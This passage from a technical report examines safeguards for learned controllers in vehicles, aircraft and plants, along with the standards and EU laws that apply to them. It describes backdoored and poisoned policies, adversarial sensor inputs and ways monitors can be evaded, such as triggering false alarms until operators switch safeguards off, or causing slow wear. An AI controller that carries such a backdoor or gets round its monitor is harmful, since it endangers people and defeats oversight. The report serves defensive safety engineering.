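Bansal and colleagues' newer design relaxes this separation a little by letting the safety layer use lane positions from the learned software, on the condition that faults in lane detection don't spread to obstacle detection. But both kinds of detection may use the same sensor data, and an attacker who alters those data could cause errors in both at once. The condition is therefore easier to justify for accidental faults than for deliberate attacks.

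### When the fallback is dangerous

A fallback is safe only in the situations its designers considered. A full stop is usually right on a quiet street but can cause a collision on a motorway. The X-62's backup turn is designed for an upright aircraft, and its model leaves out wind. In a chemical plant, closing a valve might protect one tank while raising the pressure in another.

Switching to a fallback controller interrupts the task, even when the fallback is safe. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to decide when to switch, balancing safety against disruption. This may reduce unnecessary switches, but it adds another learned policy to the safety system, which an attacker might also be able to mislead.

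Learned barrier functions have a similar problem. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) notes that, without formal verification, they often fail to meet their own safety condition for some states and actions. In a camera-based navigation task, one learned barrier prevented every collision when it supervised controllers trained by imitation, but did poorly with a simple controller that headed for the goal. A backdoored policy may issue commands that never came up when engineers tested the filter with a clean policy.

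### Slow wear within every limit

A monitor that checks only the present state can miss damage that builds up gradually. In the earlier example, a valve made 8,640 extra movements a day, each harmless on its own. A filter that limits the valve's position or speed would allow all of them.

Some attack detectors also leave out slow damage. *zkSTAR* (2025) explicitly excludes attacks that degrade equipment over weeks or months, because it assumes the attacker can't keep control of the hardware for that long. But a trap that changes a stored setting once can cause such damage without the attacker's continued access.

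Engineers can address this by counting wear as part of the state:

h = (movements allowed so far) − (movements made so far)

Suppose a valve is meant to last for 10 million movements over ten years, or about 2,740 a day. An extra 8,640 movements a day would use up that allowance in less than eight hours. The attack in *Baiting AI* that increased movements by only 7.9% would be much harder to tell apart from normal variation, so the allowance would have to be close to normal use to catch it.

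*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to vehicles. It notes that driving filters mostly check for local dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether each high-level command leaves enough of a limited budget to complete the journey. This could catch a command that is safe now but would strand the vehicle later.

### Alarms that people switch off

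A second system can't prevent harm if its operators have turned it off. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. The car's automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had disabled it to avoid erratic driving. Anderson interprets this as a problem with false alarms. Uber relied instead on a safety driver, who was watching television at the time.

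The F-16 had a similar problem. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers gave it six different systems that warned pilots about flying into the ground. The warnings often came too early, pilots ignored them or switched them off, and the accident rate did not change.

Their replacement, Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and takes control only when a crash is close, rolling the wings level and pulling up. Its designers made avoiding nuisance interventions a basic requirement, and Edwards Air Force Base reports that engineers adjusted its predictions and altitude margins to reduce them further. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. This is the best evidence from everyday use that an automatic fallback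 can prevent delayed harm, although Auto GCAS protects against pilots' mistakes rather than attacks on learned controllers.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance. The detector in *SRLR* had a false positive rate of 0.68%, which would mean about ten false alarms a day at one check a minute. An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately, wait for the operators to switch the safeguard off, and then set the trap.

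### Why safety training is not a second system

In safe reinforcement learning, the same network handles both the task and the safety limits, so if a false observation misleads the network, no independent system is in place to block its actions.

Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured the effect by attacking policies after training. The attacker knew the safety requirement and could slightly alter every sensor reading at every step. The table shows how many runs broke the safety rule with the largest alterations they tested:

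| Simulated task | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal without touching hazards | Under 2% | 38.6% | 74.6% |
| Drive in a circle without hitting a wall | Under 2% | 19.2% | 90.4% |
| Turn a motor to a chosen angle | Under 1% | 22.4% | 46.0% |
| Control a vehicle's speed and steering | Under 1% | 28.8% | 46.2% |

Jiang and colleagues also tested four popular training methods designed to limit safety violations. With the same alterations, white-box attacks caused violations in 55% to 80% of runs. Attacks designed only to reduce the reward usually caused fewer violations, so a policy that withstands them may still be unsafe.

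These attacks were continuous, so the results don't show how often a single false reading would cause harm later. The attacker also had access to all the sensors, which would be difficult to get on real equipment. However, Fan and colleagues' test on a physical robot shows that the weakness also exists outside simulation. Safety training can still help the fallback, because a policy that normally stays away from limits needs fewer corrections.

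### Which delays each safeguard covers

An attacker's influence can last through a branch point, the controller's memory, slow physical change or a dormant backdoor. The safeguards cover these unevenly:

| Safeguard | Branch point | Controller's memory | Slow physical change | Dormant backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback, shield or filter | Yes, if the new path approaches a limit | Yes, if the commands approach a limit | Only if it counts accumulated damage | Yes, if the hidden behaviour approaches a limit |
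| Physics-based detection | Only while readings are false | Only while readings are false | If the change affects a measured relationship | Rarely, unless the trigger is a false reading |
| Fragile component with an alarm | If the false input disturbs it | If the false input disturbs it | No | If the trigger disturbs it |
| Several kinds of sensor | Makes the first false reading harder to achieve | Makes the first false reading harder to achieve | If one of them measures the damage | Not if the trigger is a real object or event |

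A fallback or filter gives the widest protection because it responds to danger regardless of the cause. To protect against a backdoor, it must come from a source the attacker could not compromise. If one supplier delivers the learned controller, the monitor and the simulator used to test them, a single compromise could affect all three. An operator could reduce that risk by having its own engineers, or a different supplier, write the fallback and set its limits from measurements of the real equipment.

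## Do safety standards and laws cover such attacks?

Standards and laws cover parts of a delayed-harm attack, but none of those described here explains how to show that interference now cannot cause harm later. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it mentions both poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. But its requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and they apply to cars, aircraft and machinery only through other laws.

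### Why safety and security rules leave a gap

*Functional safety* is the engineering discipline of keeping equipment safe when parts of it fail. It measures risk by how often failures happen, and it has a standard way to handle hidden ones. Suppose a shut-off valve jams at a rate of λ per hour and nobody can tell until the next test. If engineers test the valve every T hours, the average chance that it will not close when the plant needs it is about

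λT/2

If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the test is run once a year (every 8,760 hours), the chance is about 0.9%. Testing twice as often halves it.

This calculation fails for a backdoor, because repeated tests without the trigger won't expose it and the attacker decides when the trigger appears. Duplicate parts have a similar problem. If two sensors each give a false reading one time in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will be wrong one time in a million. An attacker who can fool both with the same signal can choose when they fail together.

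Security engineers start from an opponent's access, skill and motives, but much of their work concerns keeping intruders out of computers and networks. Someone who sticks a patch on a road doesn't need to break in. Analysing a trap takes security engineers to work out what an attacker could change and when, and safety engineers to work out where the equipment would go afterwards.

### Road vehicles

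Three voluntary standards cover accidental harm. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, as Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO/PAS 8800* explains. ISO 21448 addresses systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, applies both ideas to AI and covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

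According to Model Engineering Solutions, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to specify, justify and control their training and test data. This should make poisoning harder, but a developer could follow the procedure without checking for deliberate tampering. ISO says the document does not cover specific AI methods in detail.

ISO/SAE 21434 deals with deliberate attacks on vehicles. Engineers list the threats, then rate how feasible and how damaging each attack would be. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers use it to help comply with UN Regulation 155, which is binding in the EU, Japan and some other places. Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to be able to analyse attacks after they happen. It does not specify how far back the records must go, although in the earlier example of the car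 with the wrong speed limit, the false reading could have come many minutes before the crash.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It will bind the countries that choose to apply it. Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

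This approach is fairly well suited to dealing with traps, because an attacker can design around a fixed test. But it also gives assessors more discretion, so a weak argument about delayed harm could pass if nobody questions it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance on the new rules covers how to judge whether a simulation is credible but adds no obligations. SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) offers general methods for checking AI in vehicles and is also not mandatory.

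### Aviation

Conventional aviation certification traces software to written requirements and checks that the tests run all the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A network with a backdoor would therefore pass this check as easily as one without.

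Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, will initially accept only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only if training ends before use. This rules out reinforcement learning at first. EASA also excludes the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) included reinforcement learning in a draft concept paper and took comments until 12 August. Neither document is binding. In a paper for a September conference, EASA suggested that regulators ask how developers protected their data and how operators will detect cyber threats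 and unexpected behaviour. Asking these questions could expose a poisoned data set, but the paper sets no standard for the answers.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides case by case how to assess neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to assess a small network that suggests cruising altitudes. The network is at assurance level D, the second lowest, and the pilot makes the decision. It therefore has much less control over the aircraft than a learned policy that moves the controls would have.

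The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Its first edition is limited to supervised learning up to level C and leaves out information security. Reinforcement learning is planned for the second edition. The first edition therefore doesn't cover attacks on reinforcement-learning controllers, since it excludes both reinforcement learning and security.

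The target date for that edition has been delayed from June to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* also lists two separate reports, one on information security, due the same day, and one on the gaps for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. All three documents were still drafts in late October.

Europe has binding rules on information security in aviation, called Part-IS. According to Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*, they require airlines, maintenance companies and others to run an information security management system. They took effect in October 2025 or February 2026, depending on the organisation. The rules could help protect training records from intruders, but they do not set tests for learned policies.

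ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) applies runtime assurance to unmanned aircraft so that the controller, for example a machine-learning autopilot, does not have to be certified. An *input manager* checks whether incoming data are consistent before the safety monitor uses them. The input manager, monitor and fallback must meet the assurance level that a safety assessment assigns them.

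ASTM presents easier upgrades as a benefit, since developers can replace the autopilot after certification without changing much else. An upgrade could also introduce a new backdoor, and the aircraft's safety would then depend on the monitor and fallback. The standard is voluntary, but so far it gives applicants a more practical way to deal with an untrusted policy than the documents on machine learning do.

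### Industrial plants

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in industry. It sets numerical targets for failure at four levels, and the shut-off valve above, at 0.9%, would fall within the second. Where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, the standard calls for an analysis of security threats, but it leaves the methods to other standards. The main one is IEC 62443, which divides a plant's network into zones and sets the level of protection according to who might cause harm, from people who do so by accident to well-funded specialists. Neither standard includes a test for poisoned training data.

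ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a report on AI in functional safety, in 2024, and began work on a more detailed specification, TS 22440. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first, extra measures can fill the gaps for the second, and no known measures are sufficient for the third. The report has no mandatory requirements. IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 are also voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

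The most specific advice for plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA and ASD's ACSC, 2025), non-binding guidance that nine agencies from seven countries issued on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The guidance recommends that operators control access to training data, include data poisoning and adversarial inputs in their threat models, and log the AI's inputs and outputs. It also recommends that they require suppliers to explain how their products use AI and to report signs that it can act inappropriately.

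CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. The Yokkaichi controller fits the second recommendation better than the first. A person supervising the AI may not notice a trap while every reading looks normal. The recommended thresholds for switching the AI off may also miss it, unless they are based on how close the equipment is to an unrecoverable state.

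According to the guidance, international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, and AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. An operator who follows all its advice would be better protected, but would still have to decide what counts as enough evidence.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, which is binding law for high-risk AI systems, treats accidents and attacks separately (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to cause a mistake. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that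 machine-learning researchers, by contrast, study deliberate and accidental causes together under the name of robustness.

Paragraph 5 covers time-bomb attacks because they use an input designed to cause a mistake, even though the harm comes later. The paragraph also covers a backdoor that an outsider plants through training data. A doctored simulator like the one in the Daze attack is harder to classify, because it is neither a data set nor a pre-trained component. A regulator could still treat the result as a "model flaw", which the paragraph also lists. It is less clear how the paragraph applies to a supplier that plants a backdoor in its own product, since the supplier is not an unauthorised outsider.

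Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no threshold for compliance. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention security benchmarks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, repeats the Act's list of attacks in its scope statement.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these requirements in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that systems listed in Annex III of the Act now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives a deadline of 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers products under existing safety laws. The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Commission must write the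 relevant requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028.

| Equipment | How Article 15 applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety components in road traffic management and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Directly, through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as lifts and pressure equipment, if the product needs outside assessment | Directly, through Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
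| Machinery, including many industrial robots | Through new rules under the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Through vehicle and aviation law | Depends on those laws |

A controller like the one at Yokkaichi might not count as high-risk even if it were in Europe. Annex III does not list chemical production, and a plant owner could argue that the separate safety instruments, not the learned policy, are the safety components. High-risk systems on the market before the deadline are also generally exempt until their design changes significantly, and it is unclear whether retraining a policy counts as such a change.

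### Machinery and connected products

The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027, before the new AI requirements for machinery. It requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning need assessment by an outside body, although a frozen policy may not count as evolving. For such systems, manufacturers must make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These records could help investigators trace harm that took months to develop, but only if the false input reached a safety system and not just the ordinary controller.

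The Cyber Resilience Act, also binding, covers most products with software or a network connection, including many industrial controllers. It excludes cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027 and include checking components from other suppliers and fixing vulnerabilities. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting it. A dormant backdoor may go unreported for years because the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation.

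### A sample assurance case

An *assurance case* is an argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A safety case is one kind of assurance case. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* applies this method to an agent that learns in a simulator and whose policy is fixed during its trial.

The example below uses an imaginary frozen policy that sets two valves on a distillation column. The top claim is that, with this version of the policy installed, neither faults nor interference within stated limits will take the column outside its safe ranges for pressure, temperature and liquid level or wear out its valves early.

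| Supporting claim | Evidence | Is there an accepted standard for the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** nobody altered the plant records enough to affect safety | Access logs, digital signatures, comparison with independent measurements | Partly: IEC 62443 covers access, but not how much tampering a policy can tolerate |
| **Simulator:** it matches the column, including near its limits | Code review, comparison with plant records kept out of training, a second simulator | Partly: engineers have methods for checking simulators, but few records of dangerous states |
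| **Model:** the installed policy is the one the engineers tested, and it tolerates false readings up to a stated size | Digital fingerprint, structure check, directed search | Only for the identity of the file |
| **Operating limits:** the monitor acts before the column becomes unrecoverable | Hazard analysis, proof or simulation of the limits, allowance for delays | Yes, for conventional safety functions under IEC 61508 |
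| **Fallback:** it can make the column safe without the policy or its sensors | Handover tests, separate sensors, a different supplier | Yes, for conventional equipment under IEC 61508 |
| **Delayed manipulation:** no brief interference or hidden trigger can cause harm later | Long runs after a single disturbance, backdoor inspection, a proof that covers every delay | **No accepted standard** |

No document in this section specifies how long those runs should last, which attackers they should represent or how many missed backdoors would be tolerable. Two engineers with the same results for the last claim could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the policy is ready for use.

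This also limits any overall figure for confidence. If the top claim follows from the supporting claims, the doubts about them add up in the worst case:

confidence in the top claim ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆)

where each d is the probability that one supporting claim is false. If the first five each carry a 1% doubt, they leave at least 95%. But nobody has an agreed way to estimate d₆, so the operator cannot justify a figure for the whole.

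The operator can make the top claim depend less on the last row by strengthening the two rows above it. If the monitor and fallback keep the column safe whatever the policy does, a hidden trigger can interrupt production but should not cause an accident. To cover early wear too, the monitor would have to count valve movements.
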